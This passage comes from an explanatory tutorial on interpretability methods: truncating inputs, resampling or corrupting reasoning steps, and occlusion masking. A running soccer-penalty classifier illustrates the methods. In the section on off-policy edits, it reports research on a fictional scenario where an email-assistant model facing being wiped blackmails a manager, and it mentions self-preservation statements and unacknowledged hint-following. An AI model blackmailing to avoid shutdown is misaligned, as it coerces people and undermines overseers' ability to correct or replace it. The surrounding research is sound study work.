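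Baker, Farrow and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of processing time on expert anticipation*, repeated the laboratory comparison with field hockey goalkeepers, who predicted the direction of a drag flick at a penalty corner. The goalkeepers picked up information at similar times in both versions. This again supports the movement, rather than viewing time, as the explanation.

### What a longer input changes for a model

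Giving a model more viewing time changes its input in several ways. A longer clip is a longer sequence. Many video models take a fixed number of frames, so a later cut also changes which frames they get and how far apart those frames are. Some systems stretch every clip to a standard length, so the same frame appears at a different position for each cut.

Frame sampling alone can change the results. *Effect of Temporal Resolution on Zero-Shot Semantic Understanding of Rapid Human Actions* (2026) tested kendo clips at 10 to 120 frames per second and found that a measure of how well the model separated the actions did not rise steadily with the frame rate. In *VideoACE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about actions in video, all five models did worse on the 307 questions annotated at 24 frames per second than on the 693 annotated at 8 when they had only one pass over the video. The 24-frame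 questions may also be harder in other ways, but the result is a good reason to keep the frame rate constant across cuts.

Short inputs may also be unfamiliar to a model trained only on whole actions. *SASI* (Cao, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for ten existing models, using recordings of body joints in motion. It compared training each model separately on the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each action with training it on whole actions and then testing it on the shortened ones. The results for ProtoGCN, one of the ten, are typical.

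| Share of the action shown | Trained at that length | Trained on whole actions |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.2% | 28.6% |
| 50% | 53.7% | 48.5% |
| 75% | 57.4% | 56.1% |
| 100% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

The middle column shows that most of the evidence was available in the first quarter of the action. The right-hand column alone would suggest that most of it arrives in the second quarter, because the frozen model couldn't use the earlier evidence. That model's steep rise between 25% and 50% is probably due in large part to the clips becoming more like its training data. All ten models showed the same gap between the two columns at 25%. The right-hand column is still the correct one for finding out what the existing model does with a short clip.

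A moving window keeps the length constant, but it removes earlier context and starts the clip at an odd moment, which may be just as unfamiliar.

### When the two designs disagree

Progressive cuts are enough to show how early a model can predict, but showing that a particular interval contains the cue also requires the moving window.

| Progressive accuracy over the interval | Window showing only that interval | Likely explanation |
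|---|---|---|
| Rises | Above chance | The model uses evidence from the interval, and that evidence works alone |
| Rises | At chance | The evidence works only with earlier context, or the gain comes from the longer input, or the window is too unfamiliar |
| Stays flat | Above chance | The interval repeats what the model already had |
| Falls | Above chance | The interval is useful alone but misleading after the earlier footage |

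Suppose the engineer shows the penalty classifier only the last 120 milliseconds before contact and it gets 73% right. The end of the run-up is therefore very informative, even though the last 80 milliseconds added just 6 points to the progressive curve. The gain was small because most of that information was also available earlier.

When progressive accuracy rises but window accuracy stays at chance, two further tests can separate the explanations. The engineer can lengthen the clips without adding evidence, for example by adding footage of the kicker waiting before the run-up. If accuracy still rises, the length was responsible. She can also train a new classifier on the windows. If it beats chance, the interval contains usable evidence, and the frozen classifier failed for another reason. Random temporal masks, which hide several moments at once, are more useful when cues duplicate one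 another (see the section on this problem below).

### What models predict from unfinished actions

Models can recognize some actions much earlier than others. *Foundation Model for Skeleton-Based Human Action Understanding* (2025), which uses body-joint data, reports that the first 10% of the sequence was enough to accurately predict putting on a jacket, taking one off and walking apart. Most other actions needed about half the sequence. An average curve over all actions hides these differences, so it is worth plotting each class separately.

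Which input works best can depend on how much of the action the model has seen. In *Zero-Shot Skeleton-Based Action Anticipation* (2026), adding bone and motion data to the joint positions improved accuracy by up to 4% in the first 30% of an action. From 40% onwards, joint positions alone gave higher accuracy.

Claims about how early a model "matches" full accuracy can mislead, because the full accuracy may be that of a different model. *Pose-Anchored Optical Flow for Low-Latency Human Action Anticipation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) adds information about local movement to three existing models. On one dataset, two of the improved models needed 80% of the action to match the accuracy that the original models reached with the full sequence, and the third needed 50%. The remaining 20% or 50% of the action may still contain plenty of evidence that the improved models could use.

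The two penalty predictors from 2025 use different rules for ending their clips. Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe end a clip when the distance from the kicker's foot to the ball falls to a set fraction of the distance from the ball to the middle of the goal. They measure both distances in the image, so the rule adjusts for zoom. They trained a separate model for each of three fractions and tested it on 113 clips.

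| Foot-to-ball distance as a share of ball-to-goal distance | Accuracy (left, middle or right) |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 60.2% |
| 0.25 | 76.1% |
| 0.15 | 89.4% |

The penalty spot is 11 metres from the goal line, so 0.15 would be about 1.7 metres on the pitch, though the camera angle distorts this. Because they retrained the model at every cut, the rise shows that more information about direction becomes available as the kicker approaches, but it doesn't show what one fixed model would do. Every model received eight frames spread evenly from the referee's signal to the cut. In their example of a 100-frame clip, the frames are 14 apart, or more than half a second at 25 frames per second. Only the last frame or two would then show the final stride, and those frames seem to account for much of the gain.

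*Predicting Soccer Penalty Kick Direction Using Human Action Recognition* uses 48 frames per clip: 32 of the run-up, 8 before the kick and 8 after it. The clips include the follow-through, which a goalkeeper sees too late. The best of 22 models chose correctly between left and right 63.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the real goalkeepers. But always answering "right" would score 57%, because 303 of the 532 kicks that went left or right went right. In the three-way version, the best model scored 51.9%, and always answering "right" would score 47.3%. Picking the best of 22 models also inflates the result a little.

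Surprisingly, the predictor that stops before contact scores much higher than the one that also sees the follow-through. One possible reason is that the lower-scoring predictor pastes the kicker onto a still background, while Ranasinghe and Ranasinghe's model receives the whole scene, including the goalkeeper. The goalkeeper's early dive could help predict the kick if the kicker reacts to it. The datasets also differ, so we can't tell from the two scores which cue made the difference.

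### Following a prediction through a patient's record

Hospital models often update their prediction whenever a new measurement arrives, so a researcher can easily truncate the input by replaying the record and stopping after each measurement. Explaining why the prediction changed is harder. *DynSurvX* (2026) explains these changes for models that predict the time until a patient has some event. It uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by hiding them in many combinations. To save computation, it first identifies the measurements that matter, then works out when those measurements mattered.

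Such explanations can be unstable. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) compared attribution scores at moments five minutes apart for two patients, and the scores changed sharply although the patients' condition probably hadn't. Plotting the prediction beside the scores would help. If the prediction stayed level while the scores jumped, we could learn little about new evidence from the jump.

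A third design changes only one short stretch of the record. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) replaces a sensor's readings over that stretch with values from similar periods, then measures how much the model's output changes. Moving the stretch along the record helps locate when an anomaly began. Unlike truncation, this leaves later evidence in place, so an early cue may appear unimportant if something later repeats it.

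### Text that arrives in pieces

Quiz questions are a natural test for language models because they start with obscure clues and end with easy ones. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) revealed 243 such questions clue by clue. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both now old models, stayed below 50% accuracy until they had at least 90% of the clues. But the question writers used GPT-3.5 as they wrote and aimed to keep it wrong until the second-last sentence or later. The late rise in accuracy therefore partly reflects how they wrote the questions.

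In medical cases, a model may answer long before it has enough evidence. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) split 1,035 cases into pieces and told models to wait until they had enough information, but more than 55% of the answers came within the first two pieces. On one set of 600 cases, GPT-5-mini's first answers were 76.5% correct, and its answers after the last piece were 94.8% correct. It scored 95.0% when the question came only at the end.

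They also rejoined the pieces and gave them to the models all at once. Accuracy fell by less than one point on average compared with the original text, so the splitting itself had lost very little information. Any study that cuts up text should include this check.

The point at which a model commits to an answer is thus a poor guide to when the evidence arrived. *TCM-DiagCommit* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, also shows this. Average accuracy on its hard cases rose only from 19.2% to 27.3% between the first and third stages of evidence. Yet models committed to a diagnosis in 1–14% of cases at the first stage and 45–81% at the second.

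Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tracked each model's prediction before it chose to answer. After each new piece of evidence, they copied the conversation, made the model answer immediately in the copy, and recorded the probability it gave each of ten diagnoses. The original conversation continued unchanged. Three other AI models had marked the point in each of the 1,050 cases where the evidence ruled out every diagnosis but one. At that point, the nine tested models' average probability for the correct diagnosis ranged from 0.70 to 0.86, counting only cases that the model hadn't already answered.

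Changing the order of the evidence before that point changed 29% to 53% of the final outcomes, even though the probabilities at that point were similar. So a curve from one fixed order mixes the effect of each piece's content with the effect of its position. Averaging over several orders is better when the text still makes sense after reordering. The researchers also compared adding repeated evidence with adding irrelevant text. The model's next response differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of these comparisons, although neither addition contained new evidence.

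A language model may also do well on an unfinished question because it remembers the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6%. On a newer set of problems, it answered only 2% correctly from the same share of the text. An accuracy curve on MATH-500 would have suggested that the evidence arrives early, although the model was mostly recalling problems from training.

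But a model can also reproduce the missing text without having memorized it. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested seven models on 60 recent competition problems, half of them newer than every model. Given 80% of the text, the models completed 8.6% of the problems word for word, often because only a short stock request such as "Find m+n" remained. Given 40% or 60%, they completed none. Anand recommends showing at most 60% of a problem and including similar problems published after the models' training. If accuracy from the first 60% is high on the old problems and near zero on the new ones, the early part of the curve mostly reflects memory.

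## Removing or altering single reasoning steps to find which ones matter

Researchers can stop a language model partway through its reasoning and make it answer at once. Repeating this after every sentence shows when the forced answer settles, but not which earlier sentence settled it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model set out to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led it to 19. Forcing an answer right after that sentence shows no benefit, because the model hasn't done the arithmetic yet. When the researchers repeatedly let the model continue from there, it reached 19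 far more often than when it restarted from just before the sentence.

### Four ways to intervene on a step

Suppose the engineer gives a language model a written description of a penalty run-up and asks whether the kick will go left or right. The model reasons in four sentences: "The kicker is right-footed. His hips are open. Right-footed kickers with open hips tend to shoot right. So the kick will go right." She wants to know whether the second sentence affects the model's answer.

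| Intervention | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence, then force an answer | All the other text, before and after | Does the answer depend on this sentence, given the rest? |
| Corrupt it ("his hips are closed"), then force an answer | All the other text, before and after | Does the answer follow what this sentence states, given the rest? |
| Block later text from attending to it | Every word, including the sentence itself | Which later sentences draw directly on it? |
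| Resample it and let the model continue | The question and the text before the sentence | How does writing this sentence, and not another, change where the reasoning ends up? |

Deleting the sentence about the hips would probably change nothing, because the last two sentences still give the conclusion. Corrupting it creates a contradiction, and the result depends on which of the conflicting statements the model follows. In both tests, the model reads a finished text that someone else has edited. An experimenter can also delete or corrupt a step and let the model write the rest, but that tests whether the model can recover from the gap or error.

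A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text as it processes each token. Researchers can block attention to a chosen sentence, which stops later tokens from using it without changing the text, and then measure how much the model's predictions for those tokens change. This shows direct links between sentences, while resampling measures the total effect, including everything the sentence leads the model to write next.

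### Resampling from every sentence

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences. They ran the model 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the final answers. Their measure of importance is

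importance(S) = D[ p(answer | a different sentence in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The phrase "a different sentence" matters because a model often writes the same thing again in other words, and those runs say little about what the sentence contributed. The researchers therefore kept only replacements whose meaning differed enough, according to a measure of sentence similarity.

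In the penalty example, suppose 90 of the 100 runs that keep the sentence about the hips end in "right". Of the 100 runs that start just before it, 60 produce an equivalent sentence and are excluded. If 22 of the other 40 end in "right", the sentence has raised the share of runs ending in "right" from 55% to 90%, and its importance is about 0.41. With fewer than ten usable runs, the estimate is very noisy.

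Forced answers shifted most after calculations, but resampling gave the highest importance to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, such as a decision to go back and check. This makes sense if the plan largely determines which calculations follow. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same pattern.

The researchers also blocked attention to each sentence in turn. In the base-16 example, this linked the decision to recheck the answer of 20 with the later sentence explaining why 20 was wrong. Across the 20 pieces of reasoning, the links found by blocking and by resampling had an average correlation of only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because one method measures direct effects and the other total effects. But the researchers acknowledge that blocking also puts the model in a condition that did not occur in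 training.

The resampling experiment used problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, which left plenty of room for a single sentence to change the outcome. On problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, resampling would find few important sentences, even if the model relied heavily on its reasoning.

Resampling every sentence 100 times takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a design that needs less to study how a model decides whether to interview a job candidate. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a CV, restarted the model once from each sentence, and pooled sentences with similar meanings. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time, but writing it had almost no effect because the earlier text had already led to that answer. For one CV, a reminder that the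 question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" by 7.5 percentage points.

### Text the model would not have written

A handwritten edit may be something the model would never write at that point. Researchers call such an edit off-policy, and they call a sentence on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text. In slides from 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that the model corrects off-policy text as an error or ignores it as irrelevant. So a small effect may mean that the model corrected or ignored the edit, even if the original step mattered a lot.

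Macar and colleagues tested how inserting sentences into a model's reasoning affects what follows. They used a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that a manager plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers inserted sentences from four sources, expressing such things as doubt or ethical concern, and checked whether the next part of the reasoning changed in response. They did the same with a whistleblowing scenario and with mathematics problems.

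| Source of the inserted sentence | No reaction: blackmail | No reaction: whistleblowing | No reaction: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the first two settings, the models ignored resampled sentences least often. Resampled sentences also changed the final decision much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing entirely, while the other three kinds had almost no effect. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The experiment therefore strongly supports resampling over handwritten edits for decisions like blackmail, but not for mathematics.

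Resampling also has a repair problem, because a model may leave out an idea at one point and write it later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed away, counted the rounds this took, and compared outcomes using only runs where nothing similar reappeared. Before this correction, all kinds of sentence in the blackmail reasoning looked about equally important. Afterwards, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important, while statements such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared within about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision. This is evidence only about the written sentences, so the model could still have some tendency towards self-preservation that doesn't depend on writing it down.

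Sometimes no single step is decisive. In another experiment, researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 cases where it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then put progressively longer pieces of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The share of runs ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the pieces got longer, so looking for one misleading sentence would have missed most of the effect.

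Whether a model repairs an edit also depends on whether it can keep reasoning afterwards. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) inserted a sentence announcing an error and a wrong answer at 90 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model's forced answer had been correct. An answer forced immediately afterwards matched the inserted one 64.4% of the time and was correct only 32.2% of the time. The paper concludes that the model should keep reasoning at such a point. Forcing an answer straight after an edit measures how readily the model repeats what it has just read, before it can check it.

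### When a corruption test finds the answer line

Many corruption tests use worked solutions that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that these tests can mostly detect where that line is. Garcia corrupted the first, middle or final third of solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, by changing numbers and swapping operations. He then removed the answer line, left the reasoning in place and repeated the test. The results below are for Qwen 2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model.

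| Part corrupted | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97% | 89.7% |
| Final third | 21% | 92% |

When the answer line is present, only the final third seems to matter. Without it, the middle third matters most, and corrupting the final third causes a drop of 4 points instead of 76. That is a 19-fold reduction, but the ratio is imprecise because it divides by a small number: among 300 answers, 18 got worse and 6 got better. The true drop could easily be 7 points, which would still be a very large reduction, about 11-fold.

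The model scored only 6% from the question alone, so it needed the reasoning text. The drops in the right-hand column are small presumably because the model could recover from damage to one third of the text by using the other two.

Garcia found the reverse pattern in 60 artificial problems whose first steps define the quantities and whose last steps don't state the answer. Corrupting the first third lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the final third lowered it only to 70%.

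He also varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. With corrupted reasoning and a correct answer line, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 95% and the newer Qwen3-8B scored 99%. With correct reasoning and a wrong answer line, they scored 40% and 35%, respectively. In a larger set of models, he measured how often each repeated a wrong final line after correct reasoning.

| Model | Parameters | Followed the wrong answer |
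|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 100% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 7 billion | 98% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 73% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 48% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 1% |

The fall from 100% to 1% within the Qwen 2.5 family overstates the effect of size, because the 7-billion-parameter model was given a more strongly worded wrong answer. With the same plain wording, the rate of following the wrong answer still fell steeply, from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter model could also solve 30% of the problems from the question alone, compared with 5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, so it was better able to detect a mistake. Garcia tested no larger models, and his results give little reason to expect the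 same problem in today's strongest models.

Qwen 2.5-3B still followed a wrong final line 69% of the time when it read reasoning it had written itself, so off-policy text doesn't explain these results. The position of the wrong answer mattered. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen followed it 59% of the time when it came at the end, but only 2% when it came in a header before the question.

Garcia recommends three controls for any corruption study:

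1. Compare accuracy with the reasoning supplied against accuracy from the question alone. If there is no clear gap, the model may not need the reasoning, and the corruption results can't be interpreted.
2. Record where the text states the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

When the answer always appears in the same place, he also advises repeating the test without that line. The replacement text needs checking too. One filler, "Let me verify this computation", led the 7-billion-parameter Qwen to give 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. A more neutral filler avoided that, but accuracy on uncorrupted solutions still fell from 61% to 27%.

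### Why some answers settle early and others do not

Garcia also had models write their own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems and forced an answer after each step. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 1.5% of the time before any reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% at the end. He defines early commitment as the number of correct answers after the first step divided by the number at the end. This ratio was 3.5% for this model and 4.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

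*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) seems to report the opposite. In about half of the multiple-choice cases, the answer forced before any reasoning stayed the same at every later step.

The two figures measure different things. A wrong first answer that the model keeps to the end counts as unchanged, but not as early commitment in Garcia's sense. A correct answer that settles at the second step doesn't count as early commitment either.

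Guessable options probably account for part of the gap. With four options, a random first guess matches the final answer a quarter of the time, whereas a guessed number in an arithmetic problem almost never does, but this leaves much of the 50% unexplained. The kind of task may matter more, since a model can often recall a fact at once but has to calculate a sum. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It pressured a reasoning model to abandon correct answers, then measured how often the written reasoning still supported the correct answer when the model first changed its stated answer. The reasoning did so in 50% and 51% of cases on two multiple-choice sets, 55% on questions with short free-form answers and only 32% on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The short-answer questions therefore gave similar results to the multiple-choice ones, even though they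 had no options to guess from. The paper attributes the lower GSM8K figure to the answer being the last step of the calculation.

How early an answer settles also depends on the model. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), earlier studies found that answers settle sooner in larger models and on easier problems. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) compared three models on the same four sets of problems. Gemma 4 typically settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

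Resampling can also make an answer look settled when forcing the model to answer immediately would not. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracked how likely a model was to reach the correct answer, and found that better models more often had a high likelihood from the first step. But a model that reliably solves a problem can have a high likelihood at the start, before it has worked out the answer. An experimenter could separate the effects of answer options, task and model by giving several models the same arithmetic problems with and without options, and reporting both forced answers and resampling results.

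### Damage before and after the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues tested whether reasoning still matters once the answer has settled by corrupting numbers in the reasoning. They treated the sentence that raised the model's confidence most as the boundary where the answer settled, and kept only cases where the text up to that sentence was enough to reproduce the final answer. They took gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and changed a share of the numbers by between 1 and 5, either before or after that point. Then they forced the model to answer again.

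| Numbers changed | Answer survived damage before the boundary | Answer survived damage after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later reasoning has little or no influence on the answer. But the two conditions also differ in how much undamaged text the model had, which may explain some of the gap between 61% and 95%. When they corrupted the earlier part, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text from which to recover the answer. When they corrupted the later part, they kept the full text, including an intact first part that was already known to be enough.

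The 72% figure also fits poorly with their conclusion. When half the numbers in the later part were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, even though the intact text before the boundary had been enough to give the answer by itself. The later part can evidently influence a forced answer when it contradicts the earlier part. Garcia's results suggest a reason, since the later part often restates the answer and the corruption may have altered those restatements.

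A fairer comparison would corrupt the earlier part while keeping the rest of the text. If survival at 20% corruption then rose from 61% to nearly 95%, most of the original gap would be due to the missing text. Removing every explicit statement of the answer and repeating both conditions would show how much of the remaining effect comes from the reasoning.

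## Masking parts of an input to find which cues are used

Truncation can show that the last stride of a run-up matters, but not which part of the body the classifier uses during that stride. To find out, the engineer has to hide one part and leave the others in view. The best-known way to do this for neural networks comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across a photograph, ran an image classifier at every position of the square, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct class. Plotting each probability at the square's position gives a map with low values where the square covered something the classifier relied on.

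One photograph showed a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped when the square covered the dog's face. A second map showed the most probable label for each position of the square. When the square covered the face but not the ball, that label was "tennis ball".

Most later work records a difference. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the score of part *i* as

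R_i = f(x) − f(x with part i removed)

where *x* is the input and *f* is the model's output for a chosen answer. If hiding the shoulders lowers the confidence in "left" from 0.9 to 0.6, the shoulders score 0.3. A negative score means that the output rose when the part disappeared. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) treats such a part as evidence against the answer. In a picture of a cat and a dog, for example, hiding the dog may raise the score for "cat".

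The scored answer can be the correct one, as in Zeiler and Fergus's maps, or the one the model originally gave, as in a lecture by Fleuret, *Visualizing the processing in the input*. The choice matters only when the model is wrong. Scoring the model's own answer then helps explain the mistake, while scoring the correct answer shows which parts of the input raised or lowered that answer's score.

### Which output to measure

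The output *f* is often a probability, but near 0 and 1 a probability barely moves even when the model's raw scores change a lot. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which is less than one percentage point but requires the raw score for that answer to increase by 9.22. Log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), make such changes visible.

For a single clip, probability and log-odds rank the parts in the same order, because log-odds always rise with probability. The two rankings can differ when the results are averaged over several clips.

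| | Confidence in "left", clip 1 | Confidence in "left", clip 2 | Average fall in probability | Average fall in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.999 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| Shoulders hidden | 0.959 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0 |
| Arms hidden | 0.999 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 1 |

The arms matter four times as much as the shoulders when measured by probability, and only hiding the arms changed an answer. The shoulders matter almost six times as much as the arms when measured by log-odds, because log-odds give a lot of weight to the first clip, where the model lost much of its evidence but was still almost certain.

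In real models, the ranking of features can depend on how the output is measured. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that the order of the most important features across a dataset changed depending on whether the scores explained probabilities or log-odds. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) compared rankings of the words in 120 prompts when the output was a word's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. The average rank correlations were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. Nguyen used a method that averages gradients over many inputs between a blank and the real one, so the disagreement may be smaller for occlusion.

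Raw scores can also mislead. If a mask lowers the raw scores of all the answers equally, the hidden part will look important even though every probability is unchanged.

Probability or log-odds are best for detecting weak effects, and changes in the model's answer are best for testing whether a cue affects its decisions. Accuracy is easy to compare with chance, but it requires correct labels and misses changes that cancel out across examples.

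### How much to hide at once

The engineer also has to choose the unit that each mask removes. In an image, it could be a pixel, a square patch, an object or a body part. In text, it could be a word, a sentence or a document that a search system retrieved for the model.

The effects of masking very small units are hard to interpret. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found that removing a single pixel affected an image classifier's prediction, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer was hard to make sense of. The maps of these effects for larger patches were not simply averages of the maps for smaller ones. If one pixel of an elephant's ear is missing, a network can often use the neighbouring pixels instead because they look much the same, but it can't when the whole ear is missing.

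Masking larger units gives clearer effects but less detail. If a model answers a question from five retrieved documents, removing one document at a time shows which of them the answer depends on. Removing single words from a document may not change the answer if the document repeats the fact elsewhere.

With a language model, the engineer must also decide whether the words the model has already generated count as units. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact and she wants to know which passage of the source led to it. The words just before the invented fact help the model predict it, so they may get high scores, but those scores don't identify the passage. In Nguyen's test, the generated words received 29% of the total attribution, more than the 25% for the user's question. Excluding them also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and on average only about half of the top five stayed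 there.

For an answer several words long, Nguyen recommends keeping the original answer and measuring how much its probability drops when part of the prompt is removed. Letting the model write a new answer is also reasonable, but that measures whether the removal changes what the model writes.

### Patch size and step

In an example from *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), the occlusion map was concentrated on the main subject of the photograph only when the patches were large. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) mapped the evidence for the label "matchstick" and found that the marked area around the flame grew as the patch got larger. This is expected because a large patch starts to cover the flame while its centre is still some distance away, so the width of a marked area depends partly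 on the width of the patch.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) tried six patch sizes from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels and chose 35 × 35 as a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. That choice was based on how the map looks, and a good-looking map can still miss what the model uses. Publishing maps at several sizes is safer. A cue that appears at only one size may still be real, because a patch can be too small to cover a large cue or large enough to cover two cues at once.

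The step is the distance the patch moves each time. Fleuret moves a 32-pixel square two pixels at a time. On a 224 × 224-pixel image, that makes 97 × 97 = 9,409 positions, and the model has to run once for each. A step of 32 pixels would need only 49 runs, but a cue on the border between two positions would never be fully covered. Small steps avoid this and make the map smoother, but they add less detail than they appear to, because each square shares 94% of its area with the next one.

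### Suspected cues and unexpected ones

A regular grid of patches can reveal a cue nobody had thought of. Zeiler and Fergus slid a square across a photograph of a car and found that the strongest internal feature in a late layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier's answer depended most on a wheel. For the penalty classifier, a grid could reveal that the goalkeeper's lean or a caption at the edge of the frame affects the prediction.

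Researchers can choose which parts to mask by hand to test a specific hypothesis and compare the same part across inputs. Zeiler and Fergus hid the left eye, the right eye or the nose in five photographs of dogs, and checked whether hiding the same part changed the network's internal activity in a similar way each time. In the fifth layer, the changes were more consistent than when they hid random places, but in the seventh layer there was little difference between the two.

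Hand-chosen units are more attractive for video, because a patch at a fixed position may cover the kicker's leg in one frame and only grass in the next. A mask that follows the leg avoids this. But if the mask has the leg's outline, its movement still shows how the leg swings, so a looser shape is better.

A sensible plan is to run a grid of masks on some of the clips, pick the regions with the largest effects, and test those regions with hand-chosen masks on other clips. Using the same clips for both steps would favour regions that looked important by luck.

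The engineer now masks three body parts in the 500 clips, one at a time, from the start of the run-up to contact.

| Part hidden | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 80% | – |
| Kicking leg | 330 | 66% | 14 points |
| Standing foot | 385 | 77% | 3 points |
| Hips | 395 | 79% | 1 point |

The classifier beats chance by 30 points, and hiding the kicking leg removes nearly half of that advantage. Some of the drop may come from the mask itself, since it covers more of the picture than the foot mask does. The next section covers what to put in the masked area. The effects of the foot and the hips are small enough that a different set of 500 clips might reverse their order.

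Hiding the hips lowers the classifier's score by only one point, and the classifier barely beat chance when it saw only the hips, so there is little sign that it uses them. It could still be using them alongside another cue that makes up for their loss, but testing this requires masks that hide both.

### Showing one part alone

Keep-only designs hide everything except one part. In *Expertise differences in anticipatory judgements during a temporally and spatially occluded task*, Causer, Smeeton and Williams (2017) filmed four academy players aiming penalties at the corners of the goal, then edited out the kicker's body except for the hip region. Twelve professional or semi-professional goalkeepers and twelve recreational ones predicted which corner each kick would go to. The clips stopped at contact with the ball, or 80 or 160 milliseconds before it. The scores below are averages over both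 groups and all three stopping points.

| What the goalkeeper had to predict | Guessing | Whole body | Hips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 50% | 82% | 69% |
| High or low | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| The exact corner | 25% | 63% | 52% |

Goalkeepers could therefore get a good deal of information from the hips. In clips that ran until contact, removing the rest of the body lowered skilled goalkeepers' scores by 9 points when they judged left or right, and recreational goalkeepers' scores by 22. For high or low, the skilled group lost 16 points and the recreational group 8, averaged over the times at which the clips stopped.

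The results show that the hip region can be enough for predictions well above chance, but not that goalkeepers normally rely on it. Causer and colleagues warn that experts can switch to another source of information when their usual one is missing. They also left the ball in the picture, so goalkeepers could have used how the hips moved relative to it. The path of the hips across the screen would also have shown the angle of the run-up.

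To show that goalkeepers use the hips, an experiment has to interfere with the hips while leaving the rest of the body visible. In an earlier experiment described in the 2017 paper, Causer and Williams dressed kickers in patterned kit that disguised the alignment of their hips, and goalkeepers' predictions got worse. The patterns may have misled or distracted the goalkeepers, so this is not quite the same as hiding the hips, but together the two experiments make a reasonable case that goalkeepers use the hips.

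### Hiding a part for only part of the time

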